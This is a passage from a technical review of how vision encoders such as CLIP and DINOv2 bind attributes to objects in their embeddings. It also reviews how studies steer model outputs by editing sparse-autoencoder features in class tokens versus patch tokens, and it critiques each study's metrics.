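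The probe weights also suggest misalignment. The cosine similarity between the image and text probes' weights was between 0.09 and 0.20, and multiplying the text vectors by $A$ raised it to between 0.65 and 0.78. A low cosine similarity between two probes is weak evidence by itself, but together with the jump in caption accuracy it makes a good case for misalignment.

The gains on real photographs were smaller. With $A$ trained on COCO captions, accuracy rose from 0.62 to 0.74 on the part of the SugarCrepe benchmark that swaps words between phrases, and from 0.63 to 0.69 on the attribute questions of the ARO benchmark. The new matrix also made CLIP slightly worse at classifying single objects. Misalignment therefore explains nearly all of the failure on rendered pairs of objects, but may explain only part of the failure on photographs.

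### Scenes as sums of objects

Probes show that a vector contains binding without showing how. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, propose an additive structure with two levels. A scene is approximately a sum of object vectors, and each object vector is approximately a sum of concept vectors:

$$f(x)\approx u_{\text{red cube}}+u_{\text{blue sphere}}\approx (u_{\text{red}}+u_{\text{cube}})+(u_{\text{blue}}+u_{\text{sphere}}).$$

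If both levels held exactly, the vector would be the plain sum, which cannot bind attributes to their objects. Binding is possible at the first level if $u_{\text{red cube}}$ contains something that $u_{\text{red}}+u_{\text{cube}}$ lacks. Earlier work had found additive structure for images of single objects, as in the "ideal words" of Trager and colleagues, but such images can't show how the two levels relate.

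Uselis and colleagues estimated an object's vector by averaging. In the main version, $u_{\text{red cube}}$ is the average over all two-object scenes that contain a red cube. One variant averages only over scenes where the red cube is in a given position, and another uses pictures of a red cube alone. They estimated concept vectors the same way, using scenes with anything red for "red" and scenes with any cube for "cube".

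One study tested CLIP and DINOv2 on PUG:SPARE, CLEVR and a flat version of CLEVR with squares, circles and triangles. It describes both encoders as giving one vector per image, but doesn't specify which DINOv2 vector it used. On PUG:SPARE, sums of object vectors explained 75% of the variance between scenes in CLIP and 78% in DINOv2. With separate averages for each position, these figures rose to 84% and 86%. An untrained CLIP network reached 47% without the separate averages and 53% with them, so part of the structure comes from the images, which reuse the same rendered animals.

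The second level, the step from objects to concepts, is harder to assess, and the additive account is weakest there. With position-specific averages, sums of concepts explained 71% of the variance in CLIP's scene vectors, and Uselis and colleagues conclude that objects add only a little over ten percentage points to a bag of concepts. But a position-specific average for "red" is in effect "red on the left" or "red on the right", so a sum of such vectors differs between the swapped scenes and isn't a bag of concepts. Without positions, concepts explained only 30%, compared with 75% for objects, and only 35% of the variation among the object vectors.

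To find out which component the probes rely on, the researchers subtracted the concept vectors from the representation of every PUG:SPARE scene and trained new probes on what remained. Recognition of single concepts fell to about 5%, while recognition of whole objects fell only from 88% to 73% in CLIP and from 79% to 62% in DINOv2. Subtracting the object vectors instead made both kinds of recognition collapse.

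The second collapse was inevitable, because the subtraction gives all objects nearly the same average vector and linear probes depend on differences between averages. The survival of object recognition after the first subtraction is more informative, because no object information would remain if the representation were a bag of concepts. But the result was similar for the untrained network, where both animals and both colours were recognised in 71% of scenes before the subtraction and 66% after it. The 71% is also a reason for caution about probes on rendered images in general, including those of Koishigarina and colleagues, who did not compare their colour probes with an untrained encoder.

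As a control, Uselis and colleagues assigned each object a fixed wrong partner and subtracted the partner's vector instead. This barely reduced recognition, and in the untrained network it raised object recognition from 71% to 88%, probably because the fixed pairing reveals which object is present. If the green lion's vector is subtracted from every scene with a red zebra, the effect of that subtraction identifies the red zebra.

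### Swapping one object for another

The most direct test of the additive account is to edit a scene by arithmetic. To turn the red cube into a green one, Uselis and colleagues compute

$$\tilde z=f(x)-u_{\text{red cube}}+u_{\text{green cube}}$$

and look for the real scene whose vector is most similar to $\tilde z$. The edit succeeds if that scene contains a green cube and the same second object as before.

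The arithmetic works exactly if each scene's vector is a sum $f=\bar f+a_1+a_2$, where $\bar f$ is the average over all scenes and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are what the two objects add. The average over scenes with a red cube is then about $\bar f+a_{\text{red cube}}$, because the contributions of the other objects in those scenes cancel. In the edit, the two copies of $\bar f$ also cancel, leaving the vector of the new scene.

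The table gives the share of edits that led to the intended scene. The object vectors are averaged over all positions. In PUG:SPARE, the two animals always differ in both species and colour.

| Dataset | Encoder | Objects share no attribute | Objects share a colour or shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| CLEVR | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| CLEVR | DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
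| Flat CLEVR | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Flat CLEVR | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Flat CLEVR | DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| PUG:SPARE | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.86 | – |
| PUG:SPARE | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.58 | – |
| PUG:SPARE | DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 0.48 | – |

The edits on CLEVR work very well when the objects have nothing in common. Vectors computed from images of one object can also edit scenes with two, with a success rate of 0.97 for CLIP ViT-B/32. DINOv2 has the same structure but no text encoder, so the structure does not require contrastive training with captions.

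When the two objects share a colour or shape, most edits fail. Uselis and colleagues suggest that the objects' contributions overlap, so removing one disturbs the other. This could happen if the vector encodes that red is present but not how many objects are red. A scene of a red cube and a red sphere would then be red + cube + sphere, with "red" only once. Subtracting red + cube and adding green + cube to replace the red cube with a green one would give green + cube + sphere, which is the vector for a scene where both objects are green.

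This explanation also fits the paper's finding that edits often worked better at partial strength when the objects shared an attribute. In the example, an edit at half strength leaves half of "red" and half of "green", and its cosine with the correct vector (red + green + cube + sphere) is 0.95, compared with 0.87 at full strength. An easy test would be to check whether the failed edits mostly match scenes with two green objects.

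The edited vectors did better when tested with probes than with a search for the nearest scene. For shared attributes on CLEVR, probes detected the intended objects in 77% of the edited vectors for CLIP ViT-B/32 and 95% for DINOv2. An edited vector can therefore be classified correctly by every probe and still be closer to a wrong scene than to the intended one.

The additive structure also holds in harder images, though more weakly. With three solids, object sums explained 72% of CLIP's variance and matched the right scene 76% of the time. The match rate was 65% when the solids partly hid each other. Uselis and colleagues used an image generator to make 625 product photographs of two patterned objects, such as a striped mug next to a floral vase. Edits led to the right photograph among all 625 in 68% of cases.

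### Combinations the model has to work out

A rule for deriving the vector for a red cube from the vectors for "red" and "cube" would be useful because it would also cover combinations for which nobody has computed an average vector. To look for such a rule, Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict an encoder's scene vector from a list of the colours and objects in the scene. They tested the predictions on scenes made entirely of held-out combinations. Probes recognised the individual concepts in nearly all the predicted vectors, but they recognised the correct objects in only 17% of the vectors for CLIP and 10% for DINOv2.

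They conclude that CLIP combines concepts in a complex way that differs from one combination to the next, so the image and text encoders never learn to combine them in the same way. This would explain both the misalignment and the near-zero accuracy on unseen combinations that Lewis and colleagues report.

Another possible explanation is that the predictors had too few examples to find a rule, even if CLIP follows one. CLEVR has only 24 combinations of colour and shape, and PUG:SPARE has 96.

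Their experiments with models trained from scratch make this a real possibility. These models learned to match invented scenes with descriptions of single concepts and whole objects. With 400 possible objects, the models recognised unseen ones reliably only after training on about half of the 400. With 2,500 or more, training on about 30% was enough, and with 125,000, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share used in training increased from 30% to 40%. Most of these models received scenes as lists of symbols, but a version trained on images of coloured squares with coloured borders gave similar results.

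The models that generalised seem to multiply concepts as well as add them. For a single object, the idea is

$$u_{\text{red}}+u_{\text{cube}}+v_{\text{red}}\odot v_{\text{cube}},$$

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The sum identifies the concepts, and the product gives each pairing its own component, computed from parts that other pairings reuse. The best fit multiplied the vectors of both objects in the scene together. The same formula failed to predict object information in CLIP and DINOv2.

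These models represent each scene with one 512-dimensional vector and score by cosine similarity, yet they recognise both concepts and objects almost perfectly. They are a counterexample to Kang and colleagues' claim that no such space can do both.

### What comes back from the class token

Another way to find out what a global vector contains is to search for an image that produces it. Calvo-González and Fleuret (2026), in *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion*, did this for DINOv2-Base with registers. They fed fixed noise $z$ into an image-generating network $G_\theta$ and adjusted the network's weights θ over 20,000 steps to minimise

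$$\big\lVert t(G_\theta(z))-t(x)\big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $t$ is the class token, or the registers, and $x$ is the original photograph.

Reconstructing a dog image from its class token gave the right texture and a recognisable dog, but in the wrong pose and position. The registers preserved slightly more of the layout, but things were still misplaced. Calvo-González and Fleuret consider this unsurprising because DINOv2 is trained to match class tokens across different crops of an image, which encourages them to leave out where things are.

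The inversion suggests that pose and position have little weight in the class token, but it does not prove that they are absent. The loss counts all differences between tokens equally, so if pose accounts for a small part of the token, an image with the wrong pose can come very close to the target. The search may also stop at a poor solution, and the evidence consists of example pictures without a score. A probe can detect a small component that inversion misses. Sonthalia and colleagues, for example, could read head pose from DINOv2's image vectors.

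The class token contains little information about layout, but it can still summarise content well. Calvo-González and Fleuret also classified images by their nearest neighbours. DINOv2's class token reached 81.9% on ImageNet, compared with 74.3% for averaged patch tokens, and 94.5% compared with 76.1% on breeds of cats and dogs. The averaged patch tokens were slightly better on textures and on Caltech-101, a set of everyday objects. Both are global representations, so the comparison is about pooling, not individual tokens.

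### Binding errors in models that use the tokens

Multimodal chatbots still mismatch colours and shapes, even though they usually pass a whole sequence of image tokens to a language model. The sequence should make binding easier, since the token over the cube can contain "red" and "cube" while the token over the sphere contains "blue" and "sphere".

In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such failures in three vision language models, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. They computed concept vectors from the 256 image tokens after projection into the language model's space, without using a global vector. The simplest kind is the average of the tokens for a concept minus the average of all tokens. They compared these centroids with the weights of a probe that pools the tokens by attention.

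To check that the vectors matter to the model, they replaced the part of every token $h$ that lies along concept A with an equal amount of concept B:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot v_A)\,v_A+(h\cdot v_A)\,v_B .$$

On 60 real photographs, swapping colours in this way using centroids made the models report the new colour in 85 to 96% of cases. With probe directions, the rate was 4% for Qwen and Gemma and 61% for InternVL. The test for combinations such as "red square" was stricter, since the model had to report the new object and stop reporting the old one without changing its answer about a third. Centroid swaps met all these conditions in 78% of cases for Qwen, 75% for Gemma and 36% for InternVL, while probe swaps met them in at most 2%.

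The vectors for combinations were largely additive. Objects that share a colour or a shape have more similar vectors, and which colour or shape they share matters little. With six colours and six shapes, a purely additive code needs only 5 + 5 = 10 dimensions. When Savietto and colleagues projected the failed probe directions onto their ten main dimensions, success rose from at most 2% to between 18 and 47%. If a token over a red square is little more than "red" plus "square", the binding of colour to shape depends mostly on the token's location, and averaging such tokens would lose it.

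Savietto and colleagues then tested whether similar vectors lead to errors. They showed the models images with 2 to 40 coloured shapes and asked whether a target, such as a purple heart, was present. For each image, they took the highest cosine between the target's vector and that of any other shape present, and grouped the images by this value. Accuracy fell as similarity rose, because the models more often missed targets that were present (correlations of −0.90 to −0.97) and more often reported targets that were absent (−0.69 to −0.88).

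These correlations tend to look strong because they are between group averages, which hide the variation between individual images. The number of shapes may also explain part of them, because an image with 40 shapes is more likely to contain a close match for the target and is also harder for other reasons. Comparing images with equal numbers of shapes would separate the effect of close matches from the other effects of having more shapes.

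A second task is less open to this objection. The models had to pick which of 4 to 12 coloured squares was most similar to a given colour. The similarity between concept vectors predicted how strongly a model favoured its answer better than distance on the colour wheel did, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84 compared with 0.60 to 0.66. But the two measures were about equally good at predicting which square the model would choose, with around 70% accuracy.

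## Changing a model's output along a concept direction

A concept can be readable from a vector even if no later part of the system uses it, so intervention is a stronger test than detection. A researcher adds or removes the direction and checks whether only the intended output changes. For example, a "wet" direction that partly represents sand may classify photographs well, but adding it to the vector for a street scene could make a captioning model mention a beach.

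### The edit and its side effects

With $w$ at length one, adding a concept with strength α gives $x'=x+\alpha w$, and removing it gives $x'=x-(w\cdot x)\,w$. To set SAE feature k to a chosen value s, a researcher computes

$$x'=x+\big(s-f_k(x)\big)\,n_k ,$$

which leaves the rest of the vector alone. Some studies send the SAE's edited reconstruction onwards instead. This also discards everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the output can change even if the edit itself does nothing.

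Let $m_c(x)$ be the system's output score for concept c, and let t be the target among the set C of concepts. The effect and the side effect are then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[m_t(x')-m_t(x)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{|C|-1}\sum_{c\ne t}\mathbb{E}\,\big|m_c(x')-m_c(x)\big| .$$

The absolute value keeps increases in some images from cancelling decreases in others. Both quantities grow with α, so comparing two directions at the same α can mislead. Suppose one direction has an effect of 0.4 and a side effect of 0.10, while another has 0.2 and 0.06. If the second direction's values grow in proportion to α, doubling α gives 0.4 and 0.12, a larger side effect than the first direction's for the same effect. A fair comparison therefore matches the directions' effects before comparing their side effects. It also includes random directions as a control, because almost any large shift will change the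 output somehow.

Editing a vector along a concept direction adds little information if the vector goes straight into a linear classifier, as in the CelebA test by Zaigrajew and colleagues, because a dot product already gives the change in the score. Edits are more informative when they are made in earlier layers or when the edited vector goes into a language model or image generator.

Which edits can have an effect also depends on the downstream system. CLIP's zero-shot classifier uses the global vector, so changing patch tokens after CLIP's last layer can't affect its output. unCLIP-type image generators also use the global vector, generating a new picture from the CLIP vector of an existing one. LLaVA-type chatbots connect a vision encoder to a language model and normally use patch tokens from a late layer. Changing only the class token at that layer doesn't change LLaVA's answer, even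 if the direction works well in a classifier.

### Steering CLIP's own predictions

Joseph and colleagues found that 11% of the features they tested in CLIP ViT-B/32 were steerable. They trained SAEs at every layer on all 50 tokens of an image (49 patch tokens and the class token), and they steered a feature on every token at once. If $P_i(v)$ is the probability that CLIP gives word v for image i, a feature's steerability is

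$$S_f=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\sum_{v}\big(\tilde P_i(v)-P_i(v)\big)^2 ,$$

where $I$ is the set of images and $\tilde P_i$ is the distribution after steering. A feature that moves all the probability to "dragon" scores about 1, and one that spreads it evenly over four words about helicopters scores about 0.25. The threshold for a steerable feature was 0.10.

A feature can also score high when steering only damages the output. If CLIP gave its top word a probability of 0.4 and steering reduces that to zero, the drop alone adds 0.16 to the score. That is enough to pass the threshold, even if the lost probability is spread over thousands of unrelated words.

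The layer matters too. Joseph and colleagues count from zero, so their layer 11 is CLIP's last. If the edit comes after that layer's computation, no later layer uses the edited patch tokens, and the whole effect must come through the class token. They also used a strength of 150, and larger values made no difference. At that strength, the added direction presumably outweighs the image's own vector, so the prediction depends almost entirely on $n_k$. The test would then mostly measure how well some word in the vocabulary matches the direction, which is useful for naming features but is weak evidence that CLIP uses them.

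Steering with SAE features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 50 for single neurons (individual coordinates of the vector). But Joseph and colleagues tested a quarter of each, about 12,000 features and only 192 neurons. Neurons reached more than five times as many words per unit tested, so the SAE's advantage comes from offering many more directions to try.

Their tests on unwanted correlations are more informative because they also edit earlier layers. In CelebA, blonde hair causes errors when CLIP classifies faces as male or female, and in Waterbirds the background causes errors when it classifies birds. For each layer, the researchers selected features that were more active with the misleading attribute than without it and set them to zero. They used validation images to choose the selection threshold in two ways. The strict version required the threshold to maximise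 both overall accuracy and accuracy on the hardest group of images, while the relaxed version allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to four percentage points. The table gives the best accuracy on the hardest group across all layers and SAEs.

| Set to zero | CelebA, strict (%) | CelebA, relaxed (%) | Waterbirds, strict (%) | Waterbirds, relaxed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.8 | 77.8 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
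| Random SAE features | 77.8 | 78.9 | 22.4 | 22.6 |
| Selected neurons | 78.9 | 80.6 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Selected SAE features | 81.1 | 86.7 | 24.6 | 36.6 |

The CelebA percentages are all multiples of 1/180, so the hardest group probably contains 180 photographs. If so, the strict gain is six photographs, and that is the best result from 58 combinations of layer and SAE. The relaxed gain is 16 photographs, which is unlikely to be luck because random features never gained more than two in the same number of attempts. On Waterbirds, CLIP is still wrong on most of the hardest group, even in the relaxed result. Gentile and colleagues achieved a larger gain by removing channels from attention heads, though in a different CLIP model.

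The best layers were 7 to 9 for hair and 2 to 5 for backgrounds. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse features are easier to separate early, before the network mixes them with other features. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only one attribute of each kind.

The clearest evidence of a selective edit comes from typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word such as "tiger" on a picture. Joseph and colleagues set 495 last-layer features, about 1% of the dictionary, to zero. Accuracy on three sets of attacked images rose from 0.66 to 0.72, 0.63 to 0.67 and 0.54 to 0.79, while ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points. Since this edit was also at the last layer, it seems to work through the class token, although the dictionary was trained mostly on patch tokens.

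*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) edits the class token directly, using an SAE on CLIP ViT-B/16. Steering only the last layer gave 68.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, steering the last two gave 65.7%, and steering the last three gave 59.4%, which is below CLIP's accuracy without steering. The paper attributes the decline to disturbances that build up from layer to layer. But each step added an edit at an earlier layer and kept the later ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of depth from the effect of editing more layers. Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether any one concept changed selectively.

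### Scoring features by the images that activate them

A researcher who wants to steer needs to know what each feature represents. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced a monosemanticity score for this purpose. A feature is monosemantic if it responds to only one concept. They rescale its activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, call the result $\tilde a_n$ for image n, and average the similarity $s_{nm}$ of every pair of images, weighted by how strongly both activate the feature:

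$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}.$$

(The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, but the reported scores of up to 1.00 would hardly be possible that way.)

Suppose a feature has activations of 1 and 0.8 on two photographs of koalas and 0.1 on a photograph of a ruler. The koala photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler photograph. Multiplying the activations in each pair gives weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08, so the score, which is the weighted average similarity, is (0.72 + 0.01 + 0.008)/0.98 ≈ 0.75. A feature that responded equally to all three photographs would score 0.37.

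Pach and colleagues compared SAE features with the neurons of CLIP ViT-L/14, using DINOv2 to measure similarity. The best neuron scored 0.01 at every layer they tested. The best SAE feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86 with a dictionary no wider than the original vector, and 1.00 with one 64 times as wide. The average SAE feature scored at most 0.23.

The gap between neurons and features is partly due to how the score treats dense activations. A neuron usually has some positive or negative value for every image, so after rescaling, a typical image may get about 0.5. If a neuron's rescaled value is 1 for 100 koala photographs and 0.5 for 50,000 other images, pairs of koala photographs carry less than 0.002% of the total weight. The neuron's score is then roughly the average similarity of the whole dataset, even though the 100 images that activate it most all show koalas. The reported scores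 fit this explanation, since neurons averaged 0.0135 at every layer, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. Comparing only the images that most strongly activate each neuron and feature would be fairer.

The highest scores can also be misleading, because a feature that activates on just two nearly identical photographs scores close to 1, and a very wide dictionary is more likely to contain such a feature. Like Clarity in the Sparse CLIP study, the score also favours features that merge several concepts.

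The score agrees reasonably well with people's judgement. In 1,000 comparisons, annotators saw the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two features and chose the more focused set. They agreed with the score in 56% of cases when the two features' scores differed by less than 0.1, and in over 90% for the largest differences. Some comparisons included original neurons, but the published results don't separate out those comparisons.

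### Steering LLaVA through image tokens

Pach and colleagues computed these scores for SAEs trained on class tokens or on CLIP's projected global vector. For steering, they trained a different SAE on two randomly chosen tokens per image from layer 22, because LLaVA takes a sequence of tokens as input. They therefore didn't test whether the class-token features they scored can steer a model's output.

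In one experiment, the token SAE was inserted between CLIP and the language model of LLaVA-1.5. One feature was set to the same value on every image token, and the reconstruction was passed to the language model. When LLaVA was given a blank white picture and asked for a love poem, raising a "pencil" feature gradually turned the poem into one about pencils. Lowering a "knife" feature made LLaVA stop mentioning the knives on a cutting board, though it still described the strawberries.

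A larger test measured the similarity in CLIP's space between the model's one-word description and the 16 images that activate the feature most. Steering raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259 with the white picture and from 0.211 to 0.263 with ordinary photographs. For comparison, random pairs of an ImageNet picture and a class name average 0.185 and correct pairs average 0.283, so each gain is about half the difference between them.

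The white-picture test used the first 1,000 of 65,536 features, not a random sample. This version of the Matryoshka SAE sorts its features into nested groups, and the first 4,096 have to reconstruct the token on their own, so they tend to be the most general. In a smaller SAE that Pach and colleagues trained on photographs of species, the average monosemanticity score rose from 0.06 in the first group to 0.24 in the last. The steering result may therefore come mostly from features that would have low monosemanticity scores. A one-word answer also can't reveal side effects, so the evidence for selectivity is limited to a few example descriptions.

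### Comparing LLaVA with an image generator

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, tested all 65,536 features of an SAE built in the same way. They labelled each feature with CLIP-Dissect, which compares the feature's activations over many images with CLIP's similarity between those images and each concept in a list. The quality of the best match is the feature's interpretability score. To score steerability, they set the feature to a high value on all tokens of a white image, asked LLaVA for one word, and measured how close that word's meaning was to the label's.

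Only 18.8% of the features were above average on both scores, and Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that most SAE features are of little use for explanation or control. But the thresholds are averages, so the percentage depends as much on how the scores are distributed as on the quality of the features. When Kulkarni and colleagues replaced the steerability threshold with the average for CLIP's original neurons, the share rose to 29.1%.

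The relationship between the two scores is more interesting. The table also includes a LLaVA model that uses DINOv2, and an unCLIP generator. For the generator, steerability is the similarity between the generated picture and the images that activate the feature most. The last column is the product of the two shares, which is the overlap expected if the scores were unrelated.

| System | Above average in interpretability (%) | Above average in steerability (%) | Both (%) | Both, if unrelated (%) |
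|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 with CLIP | 38.7 | 43.9 | 18.8 | 17.0 |
| LLaVA-MORE with DINOv2 | 43.2 | 43.6 | 19.8 | 18.8 |
| unCLIP with CLIP | 26.4 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 14.4 |

The overlap is barely higher than chance in the LLaVA models and lower than chance in unCLIP. In the LLaVA models, a wrong label would lower both scores, which should make them agree more often, yet they are almost unrelated. A clear label is therefore a poor predictor of whether a feature will steer the output, both in systems that read tokens and in those that read a global vector.

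Their remedy removes the features with the lowest combined scores, keeps about 30,000, and adds new ones trained to match concepts the user names. In LLaVA-1.5, average steerability on the white image rose from 0.203 to 0.250. Most of this gain comes from the removal, since the retained features average 0.252 and the new ones 0.219. Keeping only the highest-scoring features raises the average almost by definition. The new features are still useful because they cover concepts the original SAE lacked. In unCLIP, the same measure rose only from 0.654 to 0.664.

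Kulkarni and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.06 between steerability in LLaVA and in unCLIP, across 1,329 named concepts that they could steer in both. This is the closest they come to comparing tokens with a global vector, and it suggests that how well a concept steers one does little to predict how well it steers the other. However, the two systems also use different CLIP models and layers, the researchers trained a separate dictionary for each, and one steerability score compares words while the other compares pictures. Any of these differences could lower the correlation, as could random error in the scores.

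### Editing image tokens inside the language model

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) edited image tokens after they entered the language model of LLaVA-Next. They averaged all image tokens of each picture at one layer, then subtracted the mean for one ImageNet class from the mean for another. They added this direction to every image token of a picture from the first class and asked questions about the picture. A language model rated the answers for coherence and for how far they moved towards the second class, and its ratings correlated well with those of human annotators.

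Steering worked and preserved some of the original scene. When steered towards "pizza", the model described a picture of hay bales on a farm as a picnic. This is an encouraging sign that steering can be selective, but the coherence rating can't measure selectivity, because a fluent description of the wrong scene would get the top score.

The direction came from an average of tokens, a simple global representation, and it worked when added to the individual tokens. Adding $\alpha w$ to every token shifts their average by $\alpha w$, so the edit reproduces the change the researchers measured in the average. This doesn't hold for a direction from CLIP's class token, which is not an average of the patch tokens.

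The study also found information that was readable but apparently unused. Probes could identify the ImageNet class from the averaged image tokens throughout the model, but steering had less effect in later layers. Setting all image tokens to zero after layer 12 hardly changed the coherence of the answers. Rajaram and colleagues infer that the necessary image information has already passed to the text tokens by then. Checking whether the answers were still correct would test this better than checking their coherence.

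Directions derived from text did no better than random ones, whether they came from the language model's output vectors for the class names or from its internal activations for those words. About 20 features from an SAE trained inside the model could replace an image-derived direction with little loss, so a class that a single direction can steer may correspond to many SAE features.

### Reaching a class-token feature through the patches

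In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on patch tokens and another on class tokens, using DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. They then turned edited representations back into images. To edit a patch feature, they multiplied its activation by γ and added only the resulting change, so the SAE's reconstruction error didn't affect the result. They edited the smallest set of patches that accounted for at least 80% of the feature's total activation.

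To check whether the edited pictures explain a feature, researchers asked a language model which of two new photographs would activate the feature more. For DINOv3 features on a bird dataset, the language model was 66.3% accurate when it saw only the photographs that activate the feature most, and 68.2% when it also saw the edited pictures. Adding photographs with low activation instead gave 73.0%, and using all three gave 74.8%. On ImageNet, the edited pictures lowered accuracy for DINOv3 features from 74.7% to 71.4%. The edited pictures seem most useful for fine distinctions, such as whether a feature represents the presence of a pattern or its density.

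The picture decoder reads only patch tokens, so adding a class-token direction to the class token would change nothing in the picture. Gu and colleagues instead compute the gradient $g_p$, which gives the change to patch token p that would raise the class-token feature fastest. They then build an edit from a small set K of patch features that are active and influential:

$$v_p=\sum_{k\in K}(g_p\cdot n_k)\,n_k .$$

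The edit $v_p$ differs from patch to patch, which fits the earlier result that one direction in CLIP's global vector corresponds to many token directions. Gu and colleagues report steadier changes with this edit than with the full gradient. But the method doesn't add the class-token feature's own direction, so it can't show whether the global or the token-level representation gives cleaner control.

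### What a matched comparison would require

None of these studies applies the same concept edit to a global vector and to patch tokens and compares the side effects. Kravets and colleagues come close. They found that a dictionary from CLIP's global vectors was better at removing objects, while one from its tokens was better at replacing them. But they trained the dictionaries separately and didn't match the strength of the edits. Other studies tested selectivity in one representation alone. Uselis and colleagues swapped objects in global vectors and checked that the other object stayed the same, and Savietto and colleagues did something similar with image tokens, but the two studies used different models, images and criteria for success.

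A matched experiment could use a middle layer of one CLIP model, where the class token and patch tokens have the same number of dimensions and both still influence later layers. Researchers would use the same labelled images and method to fit a "red" direction for each token type. They would then add the class-token direction to the class token in some trials and the patch-token direction to the patch tokens in the rest.

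The choice of output could determine which edit appears to work better. A change to the class token passes directly through the remaining layers to CLIP's global vector, while a change to a patch token affects that vector only through attention. The class-token edit would therefore have an advantage with a zero-shot classifier, which uses the global vector, and the patch edit would have an advantage with LLaVA, which uses the patch tokens. Testing both edits with both systems would separate the quality of the direction from this advantage.

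Equal strength is also hard to define. Adding a vector of length α to each of 196 patch tokens makes a total change of length 14α, compared with α for one class token. Experimenters should instead scale each edit until "red" changes by the same amount, then compare the changes in other colours, shapes and objects. Edits along random directions would need the same scaling and comparison.

Scenes with two objects would make the test stricter. Researchers could try to turn a blue cube red without changing the blue sphere next to it. With patch tokens, they can edit only the cube's patches, which is impossible with a single class token. Patch tokens might then do better because the edit is limited to the cube, even if their concept direction is no cleaner, so researchers should also apply the edit to every patch in the image.
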